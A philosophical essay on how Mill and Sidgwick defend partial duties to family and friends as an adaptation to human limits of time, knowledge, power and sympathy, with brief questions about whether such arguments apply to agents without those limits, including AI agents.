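# Partiality as an adaptation to human limits in Mill and Sidgwick, and whether the argument reaches AI agents

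## Duties to family and friends and the utilitarian demand for impartiality

Utilitarianism is the view that right conduct is whatever most promotes happiness, with each person's happiness counting equally. Jeremy Bentham wrote its best-known early statement. Two later English philosophers, John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) and Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), developed it with more attention to ordinary moral opinion. Mill published *Utilitarianism* as a series of magazine articles in 1861. Sidgwick, who taught at Cambridge, published the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it for the rest of his life. Both held that a stranger's happiness matters as much as a friend's, but they also thought that people should generally look after their own families and friends first.

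These two beliefs are hard to hold together. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that "the good of any one individual is of no more importance" than anyone else's from what he called the point of view of the universe. He added that a rational being must aim at good generally and not at some part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes what follows if people apply such a standard directly to every act. A mother must not feed her own children when she could do more good by feeding hungrier strangers, or take a pleasure for herself if a stranger, or even an enemy, could have had a slightly larger one instead. Nobody's happiness gets extra weight for being the happiness of someone close to her, though she may still treat people differently, since a sick child needs medicine and a healthy one doesn't.

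By contrast, common-sense morality, meaning the moral rules that most people in a society accept without deriving them from a theory, is full of partiality, which is giving more weight or help to some people because of one's relation to them. It permits some partiality. In an example from Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, a person may give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger. It also imposes special duties, which are owed only to particular people, such as parents, children, friends and benefactors. Lange thinks most of us believe in both the permissions and the duties, and take the duties to be strong. A father may have to risk his life to pull his own child out of a river, but not to save a stranger. If he can help either his sister or a stranger, he may have to help his sister even though the stranger's need is more urgent. That last judgement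 is awkward for a utilitarian, because help usually does more good where the need is more urgent.

### Sidgwick's four classes of special duty

Sidgwick thought it easy to list the people to whom his contemporaries felt they owed kindness: parents, spouse and children, then other kin to a lesser degree, then people who have done one a service, friends, neighbours and fellow-countrymen. He added that "perhaps" people owe more kindness to their own race than to others, and this is reason enough not to treat a society's agreement as proof. On his account, everyone else can expect small services that take little effort, and anyone in distress has a claim to more.

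Sidgwick then sorted these duties under four heads:

- duties that come from lasting relationships nobody chose, such as kinship and, in most cases, citizenship and neighbourhood;
- duties that come from lasting relationships people enter by choice, such as friendship;
- duties of gratitude, which come from services received;
- duties of pity, which come from another person's special need.

Duties of pity are easy to reconcile with impartiality, because anyone can be in need, and a blanket does more good to someone who is freezing than to someone who is warm, whoever they are. Duties of kinship, friendship and gratitude are harder to reconcile with it because they depend on the relationship between the people involved.

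Sidgwick admitted that these categories of duty also overlap. A grown child's duty to its parents might rest on kinship alone or on gratitude for years of care, and the difference matters a good deal if the parents were cruel or neglectful. Parents' duty to their children seems to rest partly on pity, since children are helpless, and partly on the general duty not to cause suffering, since the parents brought the child into the world and it will suffer if they neglect it. But neither explains why people blame a rich father who pays others to bring up his children, provides for them amply and otherwise leaves them alone. People think he also owes them affection, or at least the watchful care that goes with it.

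People also cannot say how far these duties go. Sidgwick describes a real case in which a parent gives up valuable work that perhaps nobody else can do, to leave his children a little more money. Another parent brings his children close to starvation to perfect an invention. Most people condemn both, but Sidgwick could find no accepted principle that fixes the right point in between. The rules are even vaguer for more distant relatives. Some of his contemporaries thought that a cousin had a right to the estate if there were no nearer heirs, while others thought an unpromising cousin should not come before a promising stranger.

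The limits also change with custom, as Sidgwick showed with hospitality and bequest. In earlier societies people treated the tie between host and guest as sacred. By his day hospitality had become a luxury, and nobody thought that inviting a man to dinner created much of a duty to him. Customs of bequest were changing as he wrote. Not long before, a childless man had a moral duty to leave his money to his wider family, but now he could do as he liked with it unless a brother or sister was poor. Sidgwick guessed that the duty to leave money to one's children might also disappear, except where the children were poor or had not finished their education.

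Sidgwick did not think people should follow every custom of their society as they follow its laws. A progressive society has a settled procedure for repealing bad laws, but a bad custom ends only when individuals refuse to follow it, so refusing must sometimes be right. Anyone who says that people should follow a custom until it becomes too inexpedient is already judging it by its results, as a utilitarian would.

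Sidgwick questioned whether special duties are self-evident, even in the strongest case, the duty of parents to their children. He imagined being stranded with his family on a desert island and finding an abandoned orphan there. It was not evident to him that he would be less bound to feed the orphan than to feed his own children. Someone might say that he owes his own children more because he brought them into existence. Sidgwick replied that this would justify far too weak a duty. Children who would not otherwise have existed could complain only if their lives were worse than nothing, so this principle would allow a parent to reduce their happiness to just above zero, or even to kill them painlessly, provided their lives had been worth living up to then.

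The island example removes the social arrangement that makes parents responsible for their own children, but it doesn't remove the father's love or habits. A reader who still feels that a father's own children come first could be recognizing a moral truth or merely following a habit, and the example can't show which. Sidgwick concluded that the duty is not self-evident and looked for its grounds in the general happiness. Other philosophers hold that the relationship itself is sufficient grounds for the duty.

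### Godwin's fire

William Godwin (1756–1836), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes as the founder of philosophical anarchism, had put the conflict in its harshest form some eighty years before Sidgwick's book. His case comes from *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A building is on fire and you can save only one of two people. One is Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write *Telemachus*, a book of moral instruction in the form of a story. The other is a chambermaid, and she is your mother. Godwin's answer is that you should save the archbishop. (In later versions the chambermaid becomes a valet, and the mother a father or brother.)

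Godwin thought the archbishop is capable of a more refined happiness than his servant. More importantly, the archbishop's book will rid thousands of readers of some error or vice, and they will then improve the lives of people around them. Much more happiness therefore depends on his life than on hers. Godwin held that the family tie does not change this. "What magic is there", he asked, "in the pronoun 'my'", that it should overturn the truth?

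The conflict between impartiality and family duty remains even without the comparison between archbishop and servant, which is snobbish and relies on a bold guess about what a book will do for its readers. If two ordinary strangers were in the archbishop's place and your mother were still in the other room, an impartial count would still favor saving the strangers. Most people would save their mother anyway, and many would think badly of a son who stopped to count.

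Godwin's theory also differs somewhat from Mill's. Godwin tied happiness so closely to the growth of truth and wisdom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position as closer to perfectionism, the view that we should promote human excellence. Still, his verdict on the fire rests on consequences, so a utilitarian who accepts his facts but reaches a different verdict has to explain why.

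Godwin himself thought that such a choice would hardly come up once in an age, which would make the conflict mostly a curiosity. Peter Singer argued in 1972, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that people in rich countries can save lives abroad by giving away some of their income. If he is right, every parent who pays for piano lessons is making a similar choice, because the money could instead help save a stranger's life.

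In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), a reply to his critics, Godwin admitted that he had slighted the domestic affections. He said that people should ordinarily provide for wife, children and relations first, and do so out of love, but he still held that an act is virtuous only if it serves the general good.

### Standards, methods and the indirect defence

He could admit this and keep the principle because he separated the motive of an act from the criterion by which we judge it. Philosophers now draw a closely related distinction between a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a method of deciding, which is how an agent should choose what to do. For example, the right dose of a medicine is the one that will do the patient most good, but a nurse reads the dose off a chart instead of working it out at the bedside. Her standard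 is the patient's good, and she uses the chart as her method because it usually gets her closer to the right dose than her own calculations would.

A mother who gets up in the night for a sick child may be thinking only of the child, even if her act is right on a utilitarian standard because of what it does for everyone's happiness. Godwin made a similar point about a father, who need not keep the abstract principle of utility in mind while he is helping his son.

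Philosophers disagree about how far the method of deciding can depart from the standard. In 1984, Peter Railton described a "sophisticated" consequentialist (someone who judges everything in the end by its results) who only rarely thinks about consequences when deciding. Godwin would have been uneasy with that. He saw something close to a contradiction in a criterion that nobody ever consults, and he wanted people to call it to mind as often as the pious say their prayers. His reason was that affections run to excess, and he described a parent so besotted that he would let millions perish sooner than see his child displeased for a moment. Someone who never checks his partiality against the standard has no way to notice when it has become this extreme.

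With the distinction in hand, one can state the indirect defence of partiality. This is an argument that we should keep partial rules or motives because they serve the good of all, counted impartially. In its barest form it runs:

1. The best rules and motives are those that produce the most happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally.
2. People who follow partial rules, or act from partial motives, produce more happiness than they would by weighing everybody's interests case by case.
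3. So people should follow partial rules and keep their partial motives.

Impartiality is required only at the first step, when judging the rules, and a person who lives by them may be as partial as they allow. Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, allows for this partiality by distinguishing between using impartial benevolence to guide decisions directly and using it to assess moral rules.

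The fire case remains a problem for defenders of partiality, because a son with a good son's habits will save his mother, and in doing so he may produce less happiness than he could have. A utilitarian who applies the standard to each act will say that the son did the wrong thing out of a character we should be glad he has. Godwin leaned this way in 1801, when he said that few people would blame such a son severely. But he also allowed that the single act of leaving his mother might have to be weighed against the habit it would violate, and that the habit could be worth more because of its good effects over time. A rule consequentialist, who holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules with the best results, can say that the son acted rightly, provided the best rules favour mothers.

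On either account the argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which is a claim about how people and the world happen to be. Godwin supplied some of the evidence for it. A father understands the character and wants of his own child better than anyone else's, and he has more power to shape that child's life. Much of his day also consists of short stretches in which he can help the people around him but nobody further away.

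Premises like these are limit premises, meaning premises in an indirect defence that hold only because agents have restricted knowledge, power, sympathy or self-control. We can test for one by imagining an agent without the restriction, keeping everything else the same, and asking whether the premise is still true. A father who understood every child in the country as well as his own, and could help each of them as easily, would not have Godwin's kind of reason to help his own first. Some premises may still be true without the restriction. Godwin also wrote that individual attachments keep the mind alive, and if part of human happiness consists in loving particular people and being loved in return, a father would not lose this reason to favour his own children by learning more about others.

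In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, James Griffin wrote that norms are "cut to fit agents like us", meaning that morality cannot require what lies beyond normal human motivation. This is a stronger claim than that partial rules do more good. Both claims raise the same question: if partial rules suit agents who know little, can help few people and care strongly for only a few, what follows for agents without those limits?

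## Mill on secondary principles and private utility

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answers two stock objections in ways that bear on partiality, though he did not set out to defend people who favour their family and friends. Some critics objected that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill replied that people already have rules to guide them. Others objected that it is too much to expect people to act always for the good of society. Mill replied that most people can affect only a few others. The two replies depend on different human limits, one of time and one of influence, and someone could escape one limit without escaping the other.

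### The Nautical Almanack

Some critics of utilitarianism complained that people don't have time to work out the effects of an action before they act. A man may have to decide today whether to repay a debt or spend the money on medicine for a neighbour, and the effects of either choice run on for years. Mill replied that one might as well say nobody can live by Christianity, because nobody has time to read through the Old and New Testaments before each act. Christians do that reading beforehand, and Mill thought that people have likewise had the whole past of the human species to find out what actions usually lead to. Someone tempted to steal doesn't have to consider for the first time whether theft makes people unhappy.

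People pass on what they have learned as rules, such as the rules against killing, stealing and lying. Mill called these secondary principles, because people use them to apply the first principle, the promotion of happiness, to particular acts. He compared them to landmarks and signposts, which a traveller uses even though he knows his destination. His best-known comparison is with the *Nautical Almanack*, a yearly book of tables that sailors used to work out their position from the sun, moon and stars. Navigation depends on the astronomy behind the almanac, but sailors are rational creatures, so "they go to sea with it ready calculated". People likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

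The argument is that people seldom have the time or foresight to compare the full effects of every choice before acting. The rules record what past generations learned about how each common kind of action usually turns out, so a person who follows them will usually do more good than one who calculates in a hurry. This reasoning depends on a limit premise, because a person with enough time and foresight could do as well by calculating on the spot as by following the rules, or better.

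The record of past experience would still be useful, just as an astronomer on board would still want other people's observations. Mill also expected people to keep using rules worked out in advance "as long as foresight is a human quality". He was therefore relying on a human strength as well as a weakness, because preparing an almanac requires the ability to plan ahead.

In his 1838 essay "Bentham", Mill argued that happiness is too complex and indefinite for people to aim at except through nearer ends, and that even those who accept utility as their standard can seldom apply it well except through secondary principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes the likeness between the essay and the later book. But the essay describes a difficulty that more time wouldn't remove. A woman with a month to decide where her elderly mother should live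 still has to guess how each choice will affect several people for ten years, and weigh one person's loneliness against another's exhaustion.

Mill wrote that the received code of ethics is "by no means of divine right", and that philosophers could easily improve on it in many places. Sidgwick also doubted that a utilitarian could adopt the common rules whole. Some of the rules Mill wanted to change were about families, so he did not think age alone could justify a family custom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* recounts that in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he attacked the legal subordination of women to men as incompatible with the principles of modern society.

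Mill insisted that people should not confuse improving a rule with testing each act against the first principle. Astronomers correct the nautical almanac on land, but a sailor who corrected it by guesswork in a storm would probably lose the ship.

Mill's treatment of lying shows how he expected exceptions to work. A lie may get someone out of a momentary embarrassment, but Mill thought that every departure from the truth weakens people's trust in one another's word, on which nearly everything else in social life depends. He still allowed a few exceptions, such as lying to keep information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, if withholding it would save somebody from a great and undeserved evil and only a denial would keep it hidden. He wanted people to recognize the exception openly and define its limits where they could, so that it would not spread. When two secondary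 principles conflict, as when a promise to a friend would keep a man from a sick relative, people have to go back to the first principle and ask which course will do more good.

Critics also said that a utilitarian under temptation will always find some utility in making an exception of himself. Mill answered that every moral doctrine that recognises more than one consideration supplies such excuses. That is fair, but it concedes that the weakness is general, which gives people another reason to keep to firm rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both bias and slowness among the defects of calculating case by case. People are often biased in favour of their own family. For example, a headmaster who tries to judge on the merits whether his son should get the last scholarship will very likely decide in his son's favour.

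The almanac argument does not favour partial rules as such. Mill's examples are murder, theft and lying, which are wrong whoever the victim is. The argument supports a rule that parents should bring up their own children if experience shows that children do best that way. It could also support a rule that everyone should give a tenth of their income to the poorest, if experience supported that rule. If Mill is right, people need rules, but they have to learn from experience which rules to adopt and how partial those rules should be.

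### One person in a thousand

Some critics objected that the utilitarian standard was too high. Mill thought they were often its fairer critics, because they at least saw that it was unselfish, but he replied that they had confused the rule of action with the motive. Ninety-nine hundredths of what people do, he wrote, they do from motives other than duty, and rightly, provided that duty doesn't forbid it. A man who saves someone from drowning does right even if he only hopes for a reward. Mill let people act from loyalty too, but he didn't think loyalty excused everything. He held that a man who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it for another friend to whom he owes more.

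A clergyman objected to Mill's drowning case with the example of a tyrant who saves his enemy from the sea only to torture him. Mill replied, in a footnote included in the Project Gutenberg text, that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he intends to do, not merely in his motive, because the rescue is the first step of a much worse act. He held that a motive that makes no difference to what someone does affects our opinion of the person but not the morality of the act. So a mother's partial motive doesn't make it wrong for her to feed her child.

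That answer covers people who act from affection. Mill had a further answer about people who act from duty, and it comes closer to a defence of partiality itself. Even they need not fix their minds on the world or society at large, he thought, because most good actions benefit particular individuals, "of which the good of the world is made up". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Virtue aims at increasing happiness, and the happiness of the world is the happiness of the individuals in it.
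2. Everyone "except one in a thousand" has only rare chances to increase happiness on a large scale.
3. On all other occasions a person's actions make a difference to only a few people, provided that he violates nobody's rights.
4. So on those occasions he need attend only to the interest or happiness of these few, which Mill calls private utility.

The agent has to look far enough beyond the people he is helping to make sure that he isn't violating anyone else's rights, by which Mill here means their "legitimate and authorised expectations".

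Step 2 is a limit premise about power, not about how fast or how well people calculate. A woman who foresees every effect of her actions and has all the time she wants still has to consider only her household and a few neighbours if her actions reach no further. A prime minister, by contrast, has to consider millions of people, and since he can't trace what a new tax will do to each of them, he needs rules at least as much as she would if she lost her foresight.

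Mill made an exception for people whose actions influence society in general, who do need to concern themselves habitually with "so large an object" as public utility. He must have had ministers and legislators in mind, and by the same reasoning the exception would cover an AI agent with comparable influence. His "one in a thousand" is a figure of speech, but even taken literally it would mean thirty thousand people in a country of thirty million. Ordinary people also act in public roles occasionally, such as when they vote or serve on a jury, and Mill expected them to consider public utility then too. He excused people from thinking about the public because they lack the power to affect it, so the excuse no longer applies to anyone who acquires that power.

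The passage gives little support for saving the mother in Godwin's burning building. If the archbishop's book really will improve thousands of lives, the rescuer is temporarily one of Mill's public benefactors and has to consider public utility. If two ordinary strangers take the archbishop's place, the rescuer has to consider only private utility, but the strangers are now among the few people his action affects, so private utility would favour saving two people over one. Mill's "few persons" are the people an act affects, whether or not the agent loves them. They are mostly relatives and friends only because those are the people most of us spend our days with.

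The few people someone can affect are less reliably the people at home than they were in 1861. If Singer is right about giving abroad, a schoolteacher can now choose which few people to affect, including strangers in other countries. She is still no public benefactor on Mill's scale, since she might save one life or three. Someone might reply that she knows her own family's needs better, or that they rely on her. These could be good reasons, but they rest on knowledge and expectations rather than on Mill's point about power.

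Mill did ask private people to look beyond the few in the case of what he called abstinences, where people hold back from an act on moral grounds even though it might do good this time. For example, a clerk might be able to secretly give some of a rich employer's money to his own sister, who needs it badly. Mill wrote that an intelligent agent should be aware that such an act belongs to a class which would do general harm if generally practised, and that this is the ground of the obligation to abstain. So the clerk has to consider the effects of stealing in general, even though he has no public power and is thinking only of his sister's interests.

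### Sympathy and blame

Neither argument so far depends on people caring more for their own. Mill took up feeling in chapter 3 (Project Gutenberg's text of the 1879 edition), where he asked what could move people to promote the general happiness. His answer was a desire to live in unity with others.

He thought this desire grows as societies advance. People can live together as equals only on the understanding that everyone's interests count equally, and in each age more people live this way. When they work together they come to feel, at least for a time, that others' interests are their own. Political reform helps by removing the legal privileges that let one class disregard another. If the feeling of unity ever became perfect, a person would never want a benefit for himself that others did not share. Mill imagined a society that taught this feeling as a religion, supported by education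 and public opinion. He worried more that the feeling would interfere with freedom and individuality than that it would be too weak.

Mill thought that nobody could feel complete sympathy with everyone in the "comparatively early state of human advancement" of his own time. On this view, narrow sympathy is a stage in human history rather than a fixed fact about people. If a father should put his own children first only because he can't bring himself to care much about others, better education would slowly remove his reason for doing so.

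But Mill gave no sign that he expected people to stop loving particular people. In chapter 2 he said that every well brought up person can have both private affections and an interest in the public good. He thought that life is much less exciting for people who have neither, and that its excitements dwindle further as death approaches. Private affection is part of what makes people happy, so a utilitarian would have a reason to encourage it no matter how wide human sympathy became.

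In a passage of *A System of Logic* quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill accepted that some virtuous acts cause more pain than pleasure in the particular case. He thought they were justified only if the world is happier on the whole when people cultivate feelings that make them, in certain cases, "regardless of happiness". He was writing about virtue in general and thought such cases rarer than people often suppose, but parental love is an obvious candidate for such a feeling. A parent who would stop loving his child whenever that would produce more happiness doesn't have the kind of love that makes the world happier on the whole.

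Mill's most direct remark about family preference is in Chapter 5, where he surveys what people ordinarily call just and unjust. He notes that they condemn partiality only in some cases. A court must be impartial because it has to give each side its rights. A parent handing out rewards and punishments must go by what each child deserves, and an official filling a government post must go by the public interest. Elsewhere, people mostly accept preference. Someone who gave his family or friends no advantage over strangers in "good offices" (kindnesses and favours) would be "more likely to be blamed than applauded" if he could favour them without violating any other duty.

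Here Mill reports an opinion without deriving it from the general happiness. A critic could say that the opinion is one of the parts of the received code that need improving. Still, Mill plainly saw no contradiction between it and his own theory, even though later in the same chapter he endorses Bentham's dictum that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. He could accept both because he used equal counting to judge rules and conduct, and did not think it required every kindness to go to whoever would gain most from it.

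### Whether the rules partly define what is right

Suppose a father has saved money for his daughter's schooling. He learns with certainty that spending it on a stranger's child would produce slightly more happiness, even after counting his daughter's disappointment and any harm to his own habits. Mill's interpreters disagree about whether he would do wrong to keep the money for his daughter, because some take the secondary principles to be aids for finding the best act, while others think they partly define what is right.

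The names "act utilitarianism" and "rule utilitarianism" are newer than Mill's book. Eggleston (2017) notes in *Mill's Moral Standard* that philosophers have worked out the two positions in detail only since the 1950s, and that some scholars think it anachronistic to look for either in Mill. But the ideas are older. George Berkeley favoured a rule view more than a century before Mill, and Mill criticized him for exaggerating the importance of general rules.

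On the act reading, an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would have produced more happiness. The father therefore does wrong to keep the money, though perhaps nobody should reproach him. Mill's comparisons fit this reading well, since a traveller who can see that a signpost points the wrong way should ignore it. Eggleston also cites an 1837 review in which Mill and the historian George Grote argued that someone who wilfully ignores the special circumstances of a case, and so does needless harm, can't excuse himself by saying that he followed the general rule.

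The clearest evidence is a letter of 1872 to the logician John Venn. Mill agreed with Venn that an action should be tested by its own consequences, not by what would follow if everyone did the same. But he added that asking what would happen if everyone did it is, for the most part, "the only means we have of discovering the tendency of the act". They were discussing tax evasion. Nobody can point to the harm from one evaded tax bill, but the harm from a million is easy to see, and each evader is responsible for about a millionth of it. Here Mill himself gives a limit premise, that people think about classes of action because they have no better way to find out what a single action will do.

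The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs two conditions under which Mill wanted people to follow a secondary principle more or less automatically. Following it must give the best results in general, though not every time, and people must be unable to identify the exceptions reliably and easily beforehand. The second condition fails for an agent who could identify them, so she should follow the principle when it gives the best result and break it when it doesn't. She would still have to count how breaking it affects other people, who may rely on the principle or copy her without having her foresight.

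J. O. Urmson defended the rule reading in an influential 1953 article. Mill says that actions are right in proportion as they "tend" to promote happiness. Urmson argued that a single act has consequences but only a kind of act can have a tendency, so Mill must have meant that an act is right when it belongs to a kind that usually does good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Bentham, whose language Mill inherited, regularly spoke of the tendency of individual acts. This weakens Urmson's argument from the word "tend", but he had other evidence. Mill says in chapter 2 that the standard of morality may be defined as "the rules and precepts for human conduct" whose observance would secure the happiest existence for all. His remark about abstinences also supports the rule reading, since he says there that the obligation is grounded in the general effect of a class of acts.

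In the version of the rule reading that Eggleston calls ideal-code rule utilitarianism, an act is right when it is permitted by the rules that would produce the most happiness if generally accepted. The father may then keep the money for his daughter if those rules let parents provide for their own children first, as they probably do. In another version, the relevant rules are those already in force in the agent's society, so long as they promote happiness.

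On either version, an agent who could do without the rules might still have to obey them because other people need them. The best code is the one that works best when people in general accept it, and most people can't do without rules. The code could exempt excellent calculators and let them calculate instead. But a great many poor calculators would overrate themselves and claim the exemption, so the best code might leave it out.

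The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for the act reading. If rules only made up for ignorance, a person who knew enough should apply the principle of utility directly. Yet Mill says that it is "requisite" to appeal to first principles only when secondary principles conflict. "Requisite" means required, so his statement doesn't rule out appealing to them in other cases. But Mill's reply to William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher who thought that utilitarianism would permit murder, makes the difficulty harder to dismiss. Mill described a man who does no good to anyone and torments several people, so that the traceable consequences would greatly favour killing him. He still condemned the killing, because nobody's life would be safe if people could kill anyone they believed to be a source of unhappiness.

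The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by separating two questions. Whether an act is objectively right depends on its effects, and an all-knowing, impartial observer might see that the killing was right in this sense. What people are morally obliged to do depends on the justified rules of their society, which exist for beings with limited knowledge and partial feelings. *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an essay in Priestley (1985) that Eggleston's bibliography attributes to D. P. Dryer, makes a similar distinction. It holds that someone *should* do whatever causes the most happiness, but that an act is *wrong* only if it breaks a rule whose general observance would cause more happiness. On this view, the father should spend the money on the stranger's child but does no wrong if he doesn't.

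This explanation of why the rules bind human beings implies that they bind anyone without human limits only weakly. If people are not obliged to maximize happiness because they can't reliably recognize the best act or bring themselves to do it, an agent who could do both would lose that excuse. She might still be obliged to obey rules that protect other people's sense of safety, since her neighbours couldn't check that she really was all-knowing.

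West (2004), in *An Introduction to Mill’s Utilitarian Ethics*, thinks neither label fits. On his account, Mill wanted people to reason from rules in some contexts and from the effects of the particular act in others, and made room for rights and for good deeds beyond the call of duty. This is probably the most faithful description of how Mill argues, but it doesn't settle the father's case unless we know which context the father is in.

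Other interpreters start from a remark in chapter 5, where Mill says that we call an act wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. They combine this with the principle of utility, so that an act is wrong when punishing it would produce more happiness than leaving it unpunished. Philosophers call this view sanction utilitarianism. On this view, the father does no wrong in keeping the money if blaming parents for educating their own children would do more harm than good. A father who gives his own family nothing extra might even do wrong, if the blame Mill says he is likely to get is useful.

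The sanction reading also explains how Mill could think that some good deeds are optional. In an 1865 essay on Auguste Comte, which Eggleston quotes, Mill described a standard of altruism that everyone should reach and a further degree that is "not obligatory, but meritorious". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the sanction view inconsistent. On this view, whether any act is right or wrong depends on whether it would be useful to punish people for it, yet we judge punishment, which is also an act, directly by its results. An act utilitarian can also get much of the view's benefit more simply, by saying that some wrong acts are not worth blaming.

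On the sanction reading, if an agent could do without the rules, whether her act is wrong still depends on what punishing her would achieve. Blame deters people and trains their consciences, and she needs neither. But suppose she helps a stranger's child instead of her own daughter because she correctly sees that this will do more good. Her neighbours see only a mother who neglected her daughter. If they don't blame her, other parents may offer the same excuse without the same foresight. Blaming her could therefore be useful, and then her act would be wrong even though it did the most good. If nobody else ever found out, only her own conscience could punish her, and it is hard to see what good that would do.

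## Sidgwick's utilitarian grounds for special duties

Mill reported that people tend to blame a man who gives his family no advantage over strangers, but he never derived that opinion from the general happiness. Sidgwick (1907) tried to derive it, taking each kind of special claim in turn. His argument is in Book IV, chapter 3 of *The Methods of Ethics*, where he compares the duties of common-sense morality with what a utilitarian would recommend.

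Sidgwick thought a utilitarian had to show only that each existing moral rule has some clear tendency to produce happiness, not that the existing rules produce more happiness than any others could. He thought that proving the stronger claim would even be awkward, because if common sense and utilitarianism always agreed, it would make no practical difference whether anyone became a utilitarian. So if his argument works, it shows that parents generally do good by favouring their children, but not that they favour them by the right amount.

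### Bentham's dictum and the care of oneself

Some critics thought that utilitarianism had no room for special claims, an objection for which Sidgwick cites John Grote's *An Examination of the Utilitarian Philosophy*. Utilitarians and ordinary people may agree that right acts make somebody happier, but the critics thought they could never agree on who that should be. Bentham's formula, "every man to count for one, nobody for more than one", seemed to require people to spread their help evenly, but the critics pointed out that everyone would be happier if people helped some more than others.

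Sidgwick replied that if this is so, utilitarianism itself requires people to distribute their help unequally. He read Bentham's dictum as only making the end precise, so that one person's happiness counts for as much as another person's equal happiness in the total. The dictum leaves open how each of us should help to increase that total.

Suppose two mothers in the same house each have a baby. Every night, each mother could divide her time equally between the two babies, or she could get up only for her own. The dictum doesn't favour dividing the time, because both babies count equally either way. If the babies settle faster with their own mothers, a utilitarian should tell each mother to get up for her own.

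The reading also fits what we know of Bentham. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, notes that the famous wording comes to us from Mill, and that the only similar passage in Bentham's works is in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which Mill edited as a young man. Bentham gave everyone's happiness equal weight, but he did not infer from this alone that everyone should have equal wealth. He thought equal wealth would produce the most happiness because an extra pound does less for a rich man than for a poor one. But he also thought taking the pound away would disappoint the rich man, alarm other owners and discourage industry. His arguments for and against redistribution both rested on its effects, as did Sidgwick's arguments about kindness.

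Even where Sidgwick and ordinary people agree about whom to help, they still disagree about why special duties hold. Ordinary people take it as certain, without argument, that they owe more to their own parents than to other people's. Sidgwick wrote that on the utilitarian view this inequality is "secondary and derivative", so a utilitarian would have to give it up if the facts that justify it changed.

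He applied the same reasoning to a person's own happiness. In theory each of us should treat another person's happiness as equal in importance to our own. In practice he thought people should mainly look after themselves, for two reasons:

1. People know their own desires and needs better than other people's, and have more opportunities to satisfy them.
2. Most people put the most energy into working for themselves.

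The idea behind premise 1 was familiar to utilitarians. According to Guidi, Bentham held that people know their own pleasures directly but have to infer other people's from their faces, gestures and conduct, or from their words, which he thought more deceptive. Sidgwick added, a few pages after the passage on special claims, that even an adult who doesn't know what is good for him cares about it more than anyone else does.

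Premise 2 is about incentives. If a farmer got no more from his own harvest than anyone else did, he would probably grow less, and there would be less food for everyone. Sidgwick thought people would also lose some of the happiness they get from the work itself. He limited both reasons to "actual circumstances", and said that when he considered the duty abstractly, even common sense seemed to require him to love his neighbour as himself.

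A critic could object that common sense often goes further than utilitarianism, because people admire a man who gives up more happiness than he brings to others. Sidgwick doubted that they admire him when the loss is obviously much greater than the gain. In less obvious cases, onlookers can't tell whether total happiness falls, since they don't know how much satisfaction the man gets from his sacrifice or how his example will affect others. Even if it does fall, they may be admiring a disposition that usually does a great deal of good.

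### The grounds from affection

Sidgwick then turned to help for other people. His first set of reasons starts from the fact that affection usually prompts the services that people owe to their families, friends and benefactors, and that performing these services keeps the affection alive. His reasons for wanting affection to continue are these:

3. Affection for particular people gives us some of our most intense and valued pleasures.
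4. People usually return the affection of those who help them out of affection.
5. Affectionate help weakens the recipient's own efforts less than other help does, and may even strengthen them.
6. Affection makes people study what the other person needs, and makes them better at finding out.
7. Most people can feel strong affection for only a few others, and if they suppressed it they would feel very little for anyone.
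8. Affection for a few is the best way for most people to develop a wider benevolence.
9. Most people have the power or knowledge to do much good to only a few others.

The argument from pleasure came from the Earl of Shaftesbury, an English moralist of the early eighteenth century, and his followers. As Sidgwick describes it, affection is pleasant in itself, it makes the things we do out of it pleasant too, and we then share in the pleasure we have given. A grandfather mending his granddaughter's bicycle may enjoy the repair, which he would find tedious if a stranger had asked him to do it, and then enjoy seeing her ride off. If someone who didn't care about her repaired it equally well, there would be less happiness in total.

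Premises 4 and 5 answer a worry that Sidgwick discusses at greater length in *The Principles of Political Economy*. If a gift supplies something that a man could have earned by harder work or greater thrift, it weakens his motive to work and save, and also the motives of everyone in a similar position, who begin to expect similar gifts. Givers cannot easily avoid this problem by relieving only those whose bad luck nobody could have foreseen. A labourer cannot predict that he will break his leg this winter, but he knows that some labourers will, and he can insure against it. Sidgwick observed that his contemporaries had come to regard almsgiving as "a difficult art".

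People helped by someone who loves them have other motives that can offset this. They may be grateful, want to deserve the love, or want to do the same for somebody else. A student whose aunt pays her fees may work harder than she would on a scholarship, to avoid letting her aunt down. Affectionate help can still do this kind of harm, and Sidgwick claimed only that it has less tendency to do so. He also noted that alms do less damage when the giver shows real sympathy and the recipient responds with real gratitude. If so, a charity visitor who takes trouble over the people she visits can achieve some of the same benefit without being related to them.

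Godwin had already said that a father understands his own child best, and Premise 6 partly explains why. The father wants to know what will make his child happy, and his sympathy helps him notice it. On this account, his knowledge doesn't come only from living with her, and a lodger who has been in the house just as long may know much less about her. Affection can also mislead people, as when a father is sure that his timid son will enjoy boarding school because he enjoyed it himself. But people who care about someone are more likely to notice such a mistake and correct it.

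A critic could accept all this and still ask why people shouldn't try to love everyone, an objection Sidgwick raised himself. Some writers recommended what they called the "Enthusiasm of Humanity", a feeling for the whole human race, over affection for a few individuals. Sidgwick conceded that every special affection sometimes conflicts with the general happiness, and that utilitarians must therefore train their feelings to counteract this as far as possible.

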